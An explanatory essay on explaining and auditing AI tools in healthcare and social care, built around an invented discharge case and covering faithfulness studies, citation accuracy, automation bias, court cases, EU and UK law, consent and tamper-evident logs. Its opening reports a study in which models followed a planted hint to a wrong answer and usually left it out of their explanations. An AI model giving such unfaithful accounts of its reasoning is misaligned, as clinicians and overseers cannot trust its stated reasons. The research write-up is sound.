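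Afolabi and colleagues tested larger commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam dataset. For each reasoning step, the models had to quote the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers blanked out the quoted words for one step at a time and reran the model, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is limited evidence that the stated reasoning was unfaithful, because the remaining facts may be enough to support the same answer. For example, a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray could still make the diagnosis without any one of them. The researchers acknowledge that removing single steps misses such combinations.

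Their experiment with hints is more worrying. They added a line to each question stating that a particular incorrect option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. An explicit hint is a crude intervention, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as an instruction. But the hint determined many of the answers, and someone reading the explanations usually would not have known.

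Patient records contain plenty that could work like a hint. Suppose an earlier assessor had written in Mrs Hale's notes that four hours should be enough. The tool might repeat that number and give her mobility as the reason. The nurse would then think the tool had independently confirmed the assessor's view, when it had only copied it.

### Citations to retrieved sources

Another approach is to give the language model documents, usually retrieved by a search component, and have it cite them with links or quotations. A citation helps the reader check whether a statement is true, but it does not explain why the model produced it, because the model can produce a statement from its training and then attach a source that happens to agree.

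*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A working link shows only that the source exists. Researchers commonly measure support with citation recall and citation precision, which *MedCite* (2025) applies to medical answers. Recall is the share of statements that their cited sources, taken together, fully support. Precision is the share of individual citations that contribute to that support. An answer that attaches ten papers to every sentence might score well on recall but badly on precision, and would waste the time of a clinician who checked them.

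*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a checking system called SourceCheckup and uses it to test seven language models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one.

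Newer models do better on part of the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of four heart disease and diabetes guidelines and asked them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim, so that a busy reader could check the claim without opening the guideline. Results for seven of the models were:

| Model | Claims with a word-for-word quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | Claims supported by the quotations or by other text the model had read |
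| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For the other seven models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-5.2), the quotations fully supported between 13% and 67% of claims.

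Quotations usually failed because they did not cover a detail in the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but did not mention 12 weeks. As the last column shows, the missing support was often elsewhere in the text the model had read, so most of these claims were badly quoted rather than invented. That is reassuring about the answer, but the reader still has to find the evidence that the quotation was supposed to provide.

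Another language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and its judgements agreed well with those of two human annotators from the research team. The researchers describe their set-up as favourable to the models because every question had an answer in the guidelines. They also note that a fully supported claim can be clinically wrong, for instance if the guideline is out of date.

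### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Wrong advice can strongly influence experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. This tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence is called automation bias, and regulators have hoped that explanations would counteract it.

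*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of that hope. It took place in 2022 and early 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

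Without AI, participants were 73.0% accurate. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The study found no reliable benefit, though it doesn't rule out a modest one.

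The heatmaps showed what the biased models were relying on, but many clinicians did not act on this information. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. Another associated excess weight with heart failure, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat, as Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports. Jabbour suggested that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, which is difficult for someone who rarely sees heatmaps.

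More recent evidence also gives little reason to expect much from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. The surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps added to the predictions. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

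Written reasoning looked more promising in one experiment. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

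The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the five-item list, where radiologists followed a wrong top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. They followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the diagnosis alone, so the reasoning does not seem to have made errors easier to catch. Part of its advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although another analysis that adjusted for correctness still found an advantage. GPT-4's reasoning led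 to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, which is too few to establish whether it helps radiologists catch errors.

Some trials can't show whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the AI's advice in that study was always correct, so anything that made clinicians trust it more would have improved their scores. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. It also found two studies in which reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into the workflow.

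There is much less evidence about care workers. The nearest is *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot study in which most participants were nurses. Participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The study contrasts this with a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall, but more on it when it was correct. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, whereas a discharge nurse often has to judge a proposal for home care that someone else will deliver. The nurse also has less time, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports widespread concern that time pressure and heavy workloads make over-reliance worse.

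A hospital can check whether its staff are catching the AI's errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting how often the clinician's decision changed from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Asking for an initial decision takes time, so a busy ward might do it only for a sample of cases.

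### Validated performance or readable models

If explanations often misrepresent how a model reached its output, and clinicians often miss the errors that explanations do reveal, perhaps hospitals should ask for better testing instead. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They think current methods cannot reassure a clinician that a particular decision is correct, partly because people looking at a heatmap tend to assume that the model used the same information they would have used. They recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals and from different groups. They still see a use for explanation methods when developers or auditors study a model's behaviour across many cases.

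The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shares their distrust of explanations added afterwards, but concludes that developers should instead build models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. Simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age, diagnoses and medicines. Rudin also warns that complicated models make data-entry mistakes harder to notice.

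As that warning suggests, a falls score could be well validated in ten hospitals and still be wrong about Mrs Hale because its input was wrong. The points table would give her nurse a chance to notice the error. But clinicians may not read a formula even if it is readable. Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues gave clinicians a readable formula, so we can't tell from their trials whether one would have worked better than heatmaps or written reasoning.

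The argument for validated performance is strongest for images. Individual pixels have no meaning, so nobody can write a short formula for identifying a tumour from them, and later tests often establish whether the model was right. Concept bottleneck models are meant to recover some readability by first identifying named findings in an image and then combining them into a diagnosis. For a falls score, both approaches are possible. The hospital can count who falls within 90 days, and if a points table predicts falls about as well as a neural network, the hospital has little reason to choose the network.

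Validation alone can't be enough for the weekly hours, because there is no correct number for a later test to reveal. The number depends partly on what the council thinks it owes people in Mrs Hale's position. A model could reproduce past decisions very accurately, including their stinginess. This favours a rule that the nurse can read and dispute. Mrs Hale also has her own claim to reasons.

It would help the nurse if each statement in the summary of the conversation linked to the transcript lines it is based on. The summary doesn't need a formula or an account of how the language model chose its words. It says "her daughter visits daily", but the linked lines would show the nurse that Mrs Hale said her daughter comes on Sundays.

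## Giving reasons to the person affected

Mrs Hale could also get the error in her care plan corrected, but she would have to know that software had summarised her conversation, see what it recorded, and reach somebody who could change the result. Giving notice means telling a person that an organisation is using AI, while giving a reason means explaining why a decision came out as it did. Contestation means letting them challenge the decision with someone who can change it.

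An organisation can provide one of these without the others. For Mrs Hale, they might look like this (the nine hours are invented, like the rest of the case):

| | What would help her | What would fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Before the conversation, the nurse says that a tool will record it, summarise it and propose hours of care, and that she can ask for handwritten notes instead | A paragraph in the hospital's online privacy policy |
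| Reason | "We proposed four hours a week because our record says your daughter visits every day. If she came only on Sundays, we would have proposed nine." | "An assessment tool found that your needs are moderate." |
| Contestation | The phone number of a council officer who can change the hours, a date for the answer, and enough care in the meantime | A form that leads the hospital to rerun the tool on the same summary |

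Mrs Hale would learn from notice alone that software was involved, but this would not help her find the mistake. The reason in the middle row would let her find the mistake in seconds, but only if that reason accurately reflects how the software produced its output.

### Home care cuts in Arkansas and Idaho

Two American states have used algorithms to set care for disabled people, and both were taken to court. In January 2016, Arkansas changed how it allotted home care under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Under the new system, a nurse worked through 286 questions, and an algorithm used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of 23 categories, each with its own number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in *What happens when an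 algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018).

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the errors emerged as its lawyers examined the system. According to Lecher, the software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The system also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and reduced care hours for most of them. Some inputs were also odd, such as one assessor's record that a person had no foot problems because they were an amputee.

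The state courts decided the case on the narrower point of public notice. Arkansas law required the department to publicise a proposed rule so that people could comment on it, and its notice had not mentioned the switch to an algorithm. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs. In May 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule and barred the department from using it. The ruling protected the public's right to hear about the algorithm beforehand, but it did not establish that each person should receive an explanation of their own hours.

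*K.W. v. Armstrong* was a class action for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. An assessor scored each person's abilities and needs, and a statistical formula turned the scores into a yearly budget for Medicaid services. The state had derived the formula from past participants' records. Some people's budgets fell by as much as 30%, and their letters did not explain why. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret, but the court ordered the state to disclose it.

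According to Jay Stanley's *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (ACLU, 2017), the lawyers and their expert then found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of data-entry errors and implausible values, and had built the formula on the rest. The state's own testing had shown unexplained differences between regions. The expert also found basic statistical flaws in the formula.

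The federal courts first addressed the letters. Medicaid regulations require a notice of a cut to give the specific reasons and explain the right to a hearing. In 2015 an appeals court upheld an order protecting people who had received inadequate notices. In 2016 the trial judge ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The judge also faulted the appeals process, in part because it did not ensure that participants had a suitable representative. The state agreed in a 2017 settlement to develop a new method.

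Giving each person a reason would have exposed some of these errors but not others. The amputee could have objected to "no foot problems", and Dobbs might have noticed if a list of the conditions used in the calculation had left out cerebral palsy. But no one in Idaho could have worked out from their own letter that the state had discarded most of its data. The lawyers needed the formula, the records behind it and an expert to discover that, and most people who lose a few hours of care have none of these.

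### What European data protection law requires

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, whether or not it uses AI. If Mrs Hale lived in an EU country, she could get the summary, see that it says "daily visits", and have it corrected under Article 16. But the organisation normally has a month to respond, and by then she would have been living on four hours of care a week for some time.

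Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Decisions that use health data face tighter limits. If a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. For decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

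A nurse accepted Mrs Hale's plan, so the hospital could argue that the decision was not solely automated. Under European regulators' guidance, token human involvement does not count, and the person reviewing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, the tool's proposal might count as an automated decision if nurses almost always accept it. The hospital's override rate would then be legal evidence as well as a measure of quality.

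The Court explained what "meaningful information" involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

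For the discharge tool, the hospital could rerun the plan with Sunday visits and report the new hours, even if nobody can follow the model's internal workings. An explanation that misrepresents how the tool produced its result would not satisfy the ruling, because of the words "actually applied".

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, as Idaho did. The Court said that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake. This is a sensible compromise, although a person may need to bring a complaint before anyone checks the claim.

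The ruling does not bind courts in the United Kingdom. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also replaced Article 22 with rules that allow more solely automated decisions, while keeping people's rights to be informed, to obtain human intervention and to challenge decisions. Under the Care Act 2014, an English council must also give Mrs Hale a written record of her needs assessment and its reasons for deciding whether she is eligible for support, and it must involve her in preparing the care plan. These duties apply however the council reaches its decision, but they do not specifically require it to say what a tool contributed.

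### Article 86 and its gap for medical devices

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of an AI output, so Mrs Hale's request would not fail because the nurse accepted the output.

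The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only to decisions that have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it. It does not entitle the person to have the decision changed. In practice, it depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply to the listed uses until December 2027.

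For healthcare, the most important limit of Article 86 is that it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. AI medical devices usually count as high-risk through device law instead, so **Article 86 does not generally cover them**. It does cover a device whose use also appears in Annex III, such as triaging emergency patients. The separate duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system also applies only to Annex III systems.

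Article 86 would probably cover only part of the discharge tool. Mrs Hale could ask for an explanation of the proposed hours, because proposing them is very probably an Annex III use. If the falls score were a medical device, she would have no separate right under Article 86 to an explanation of it, although the explanation of the hours might include it. If an AI scan reader missed someone's cancer, that person would usually have to rely on the GDPR, medical law and the clinician's ordinary duty to explain their care.

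### American state disclosure rules

Several US states require healthcare providers to tell patients about some uses of AI. Since January 2025, California has required a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers who use AI in relation to a patient's care to disclose it by the date the care begins, with more time in emergencies. Utah requires licensed professionals, including clinicians, to disclose generative AI in certain high-risk interactions.

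None of these three rules requires the provider to explain a particular output. California's exemption is also based on the assumption that human review makes notice unnecessary, which the evidence on automation bias gives some reason to doubt.

### Consent and capacity in English social care

In social care, arguments about notice tend to become arguments about consent. In *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, Lacey (2026) reports that consent was the most prominent theme in discussions held in July and August 2026. The evidence is limited to four discussions with technology suppliers, two with sector partners, and one session on 5 August attended by 54 people from local authorities and adult social care roles. Lacey says the briefing is not formal research or an evaluation. It can show what troubles some of the people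 introducing these tools, but not how common the problems are or what people who draw on care think of them.

Councils were taking different approaches to consent and to the lawful basis, the legal ground that data protection law requires for using personal data. Contributors asked when a council should seek explicit consent and when it could rely on its statutory duties instead. They also asked what a person needs to understand for their consent to be meaningful, and how to explain AI without being misleading or too technical.

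Official advice on consent differs, partly because the word has several legal meanings. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff that they do not need explicit consent to use an AI note-taker for someone's individual care, because they can rely on implied consent under the law of confidentiality. They must still tell people about the tool so that they can object. By contrast, Social Care Wales' *AI guide for social care in Wales* (2025) offers help with getting informed consent to use AI tools.

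The explanation a person receives should depend on what the tool does. Contributors to Lacey's briefing distinguished between transcribing what someone said and inferring something from it, and worried that staff could lose track of who had concluded what. Mrs Hale might agree to a recording that saves the nurse typing, without realising that it will also help set her hours of care. A notice that mentioned only note-taking would be accurate but seriously incomplete.

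Mental capacity complicates this further. In England and Wales, the law presumes that an adult can make a decision unless an assessment shows otherwise, and it requires a separate assessment for each decision. Someone who is confused after a hip operation may be able to say whether she wants a recorder in the room but unable to weigh up how a tool will use the recording. Lacey's contributors were unsure how to proceed when a person cannot agree or object. They were also unsure whether AI should transcribe or summarise capacity assessments at all. A summary that turned a hesitant answer into a fluent one could remove the evidence the assessment was supposed to examine.

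### The Oxford guidance and the suppliers' pledge

Lacey's briefing collects unresolved questions, mostly from councils and companies. The Oxford project began in February 2024 with a meeting of 30 organisations and individuals. Its participants tried to agree on what good use of AI would look like, and people who draw on care helped write the answer. The statement from that first meeting (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2024) listed failing to collect informed consent among the risks of irresponsible use.

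More than 70 individuals and organisations eventually took part, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*. They defined responsible use as use that supports values such as human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity and equality, and does not undermine or unfairly breach them. A group of people with lived experience of care worked alongside groups of care workers, providers and suppliers, and a further co-production group scrutinised all their work. The same partnership produced Think Local Act Personal's *Principles and priorities for the responsible use of Generative AI in care* (2025), whose co-authors included unpaid carers.

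The guidance consists of "I" and "We" statements describing good practice from different people's points of view. Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI* (2025) notes that these statements do not necessarily reflect people's current experience. They are best read as aims, since a statement that a person understands how AI affects their care would not specify which form a council should send or how quickly it should answer a complaint.

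Technology suppliers wrote a separate pledge, launched with the guidance in March 2025. Digital Care Hub's *Oxford project on responsible use of AI in social care* lists the pledge's headings, which include transparency, accountability, training, and risk management and incident response. Signing is voluntary. A buyer could make the pledge more useful by writing it into the contract, for example by requiring that the tool show which facts produced a proposal and let staff rerun it with a corrected fact.

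The government has since adopted some of this work. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published in September, directs care providers to the Oxford guidance and says that a member of staff must review any care plan made with AI for accuracy. This would be a weak check on Mrs Hale's plan unless the reviewer asked her, because four hours a week is consistent with the mistaken summary. In November the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), national guidance for children's and adults' services written jointly with the health department. It is non-statutory, so it does not by itself create new legal rights for people like Mrs Hale.

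### What people want to know, and what notices do

Jodyn Platt, Paige Nong and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 US adults for *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024). About 63% said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important to them, and only about 5% said it was not true at all. Answering a survey question takes little effort, however, so these answers do not show that people would read a notice or know what to do with it.

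Experiments suggest that disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 2,280 participants identical medical advice, attributed to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when told that AI was involved, even if a doctor was using it, but they did not find it harder to understand.

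Telling patients that AI drafted a message may have a small effect on their satisfaction in routine care. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Joanna Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rate replies to hypothetical questions. Patients slightly preferred the AI-drafted replies. Learning that AI was the author lowered their satisfaction by roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but most were satisfied either way.

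Lower trust is a weak argument against telling patients, because trust is only valuable if the tool deserves it, and a slightly warier patient may be more likely to check an AI summary. These two experiments measured people's impressions of the advice, and could not show whether notice helped anyone find an error. A more useful trial would give some patients a plain notice and others a notice with the main facts behind their care plan, then count how many real mistakes each group corrected. It should also test whether people can say afterwards what the tool did, since a signature is poor evidence that they understood.

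### Consent when a person depends on the service

Lacey's contributors doubted that consent is always meaningful when someone relies on a service, is unsure what the AI is doing, or has much less power than the organisation asking. Mrs Hale needs help at home and wants to leave hospital. If she thinks refusing the tool will delay her discharge or annoy the nurse, she will probably agree to almost anything.

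European data protection law largely accepts this objection. The GDPR's recitals say that consent is not a valid legal ground where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly when the organisation is a public authority. A council would usually do better to rely on its public duties as the legal basis for processing Mrs Hale's data. This is more honest than a consent form she cannot realistically refuse. But it also removes her apparent veto, so the council has a greater duty to give her reasons and a way to challenge the result.

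Choice still has some value if people who refuse get an equally good service. A nurse can offer to take notes by hand, and someone who wants to talk about abuse or money may have good reasons to accept. Handwriting takes staff time, but the tools are supposed to save time. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) cites a pilot in Swindon in which writing up an assessment took an hour and a half instead of four hours. A council with similar savings could use some of the time saved to take handwritten notes for people who object, and a few minutes to read the summary back to everyone else.

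Dependence also makes people reluctant to complain, so a right to contest a decision can protect them as little as a right to refuse. Medicaid rules partly address this by generally letting people keep their existing services while they appeal a cut, if they ask in time. Mrs Hale has no existing services to keep, so she would need provisional care based on her own account of her daughter's visits, and an answer from someone who can change the plan within days. If she were too unwell to contest the decision, a representative would have to be able to do so for her, as the Idaho court recognised.

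## Keeping a record from which an output can be reconstructed

Whoever reopens Mrs Hale's care plan has to find out where "daily visits" came from. The speech software might have transcribed her words wrongly, the language model might have made an error or copied from an old document, or the nurse might have typed it. The finished plan looks the same in every case. The person checking it can tell these apart only if the hospital or its supplier stored what happened at each step.

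For a tool that uses a language model, that means storing:

- the input data and their provenance, meaning where each piece came from and what anyone has changed since
- the version of every model, and the full prompt (the instructions and template that the software sent along with the input)
- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words
- any documents the tool retrieved, as they stood at the time
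- tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software, and the replies
- the raw output, before anyone edited it
- the person's edits and sign-off
- the time of each step.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, adds identifiers for the training data and for the process that produced the model. These would let an investigator trace a fault to the data behind it. A supplier that rents its language model from another company usually can't provide these identifiers.

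### A sample record, and what each field is for

The record below is invented, like the rest of the case. In it, the tool also looks up earlier assessments in Mrs Hale's hospital notes.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could establish without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | 20 minutes, ward tablet, 3 March, from 14:02 | What Mrs Hale actually said |
| Transcript | Line 212: "My daughter comes on Sundays"; speech model 3.1 | Whether the error arose in transcription or later |
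| Retrieved document | Assessment from May 2024: "Daughter visits daily" | Whether "daily" could have come from an old document |
| Summary model | Supplier's model, version of 14 January | Which other patients' summaries came from the same version |
| Prompt | Discharge template 7, full text | Whether the instructions favoured old notes over the conversation |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7 | How much chance the software allowed in the wording |
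| Raw summary | "Daughter visits daily" | Whether the software or the nurse wrote "daily" |
| Tool calls | Falls score: 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3; hours calculator: daily visitor, 4 hours | Whether the mistake reached the score and the hours |
| Edits | None | What the nurse corrected, and what she left alone |
| Sign-off | Discharge nurse, staff number 4471 | Who accepted the plan and could explain why |
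| Times | Summary ready 14:25, opened 15:47, confirmed 15:48 | Whether the nurse had time to read it |

Some of these fields can partly replace one another. If the hospital lost the list of edits, it could recover them by comparing the raw summary with the final plan. Nothing can replace the audio, because every later field depends on whether the software transcribed Mrs Hale's words correctly.

Tools used in social care have settings that a model's version number would not capture. In the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan of Dumfries and Galloway Council described the council's use of Magic Notes, Beam's transcription tool. Its template for general meetings keeps remarks about the weather and the football, while the one for formal supervision leaves them out. Morgan also said that when staff rewrite notes within the tool,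 it adapts to their style. Two social workers could therefore get different summaries of the same recording, so a full record would have to include the template used and how the tool had adapted to the user.

### Reading the record and running the tool again

The sample record suggests that the 2024 assessment is the most likely source of the error. It shows that the words "visits daily" were in the model's input, but not that the model used them. To test whether it did, an investigator would have to run the tool again without the 2024 assessment.

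Replay means running a tool again on its stored inputs. It shows what the tool does today, whereas the record shows what happened on 3 March. The two should agree for software that follows fixed rules. If the investigator runs the stored summary through the same version of the hours calculator, the calculator will return four hours every time.

The summary is harder to replay because it comes from a language model, often one hosted on another company's computers. Nottinghamshire County Council explains in its privacy notice that Magic Notes transcribes the audio, then an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud writes the summary. The company hosting a model may withdraw the version the council used or replace it with a newer one under the same name.

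Even an unchanged model may answer the same question differently. At any temperature above zero, the software picks each word partly at random. At zero it always picks the most likely word, but rounding can still change the output. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A hosted model handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, and all the text after that point may then differ.

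In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of the arithmetic no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly. A hospital that runs its own model could do this too, but one that uses a hosted model depends on the company that runs it to make the change.

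Replay is still useful if the investigator does it many times. She could produce 100 summaries with the old assessment and 100 without it. If "daily" appeared in 60 of the first set and none of the second, the old assessment would almost certainly be the cause. An error that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 replays, so a supplier who reruns the case 20 times and finds nothing wrong has not ruled out a fault in the tool. The hospital also has to store the raw summary when the tool produces it, because a rerun may not reproduce it.

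### Making changes to the log visible

A record is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can alter it. A common protection uses a hash function, which turns any text or file into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second input that gives the same code.

In a chained log, the software calculates the code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

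h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the new entry, and h_(i−1) is the previous code. Suppose entry 1 is the raw summary, entry 2 is the nurse's confirmation at 15:48, and entry 3 is the sending of the plan to the council. After a complaint, someone changes 15:48 to 16:10 to make the check look more careful. When an auditor recalculates the codes, h_2 changes, and therefore so does h_3, so neither matches the stored codes.

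However, anyone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later code, so that the chain still looks intact. They can also cut off the last few entries. To guard against this, the hospital could send the latest code to an outside body every night. The auditor would then compare the chain with a code that the hospital can't change.

The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. It would preserve the false statement in the sample record, "Daughter visits daily", unchanged. It also can't reveal an event that the software never logged, such as a phone call in which a manager told the nurse to hurry up.

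Deleting an old entry to protect privacy would break the chain, so the usual solution is to put the hash of the recording in the log and keep the recording elsewhere. The hospital can then delete the audio on schedule without disturbing the chain, and if Mrs Hale's daughter has a copy, the hospital can compare its hash with the one in the log to check whether it is the same file. Anyone could work out a short entry by hashing guesses such as "daily" and "on Sundays" and seeing which one matches, so the software should add a secret random value to short entries before hashing them.

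### What the law and the standard formats require

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. Article 12 lists specific fields, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. The developer of a tool that proposes hours of home care has to work out which events are relevant.

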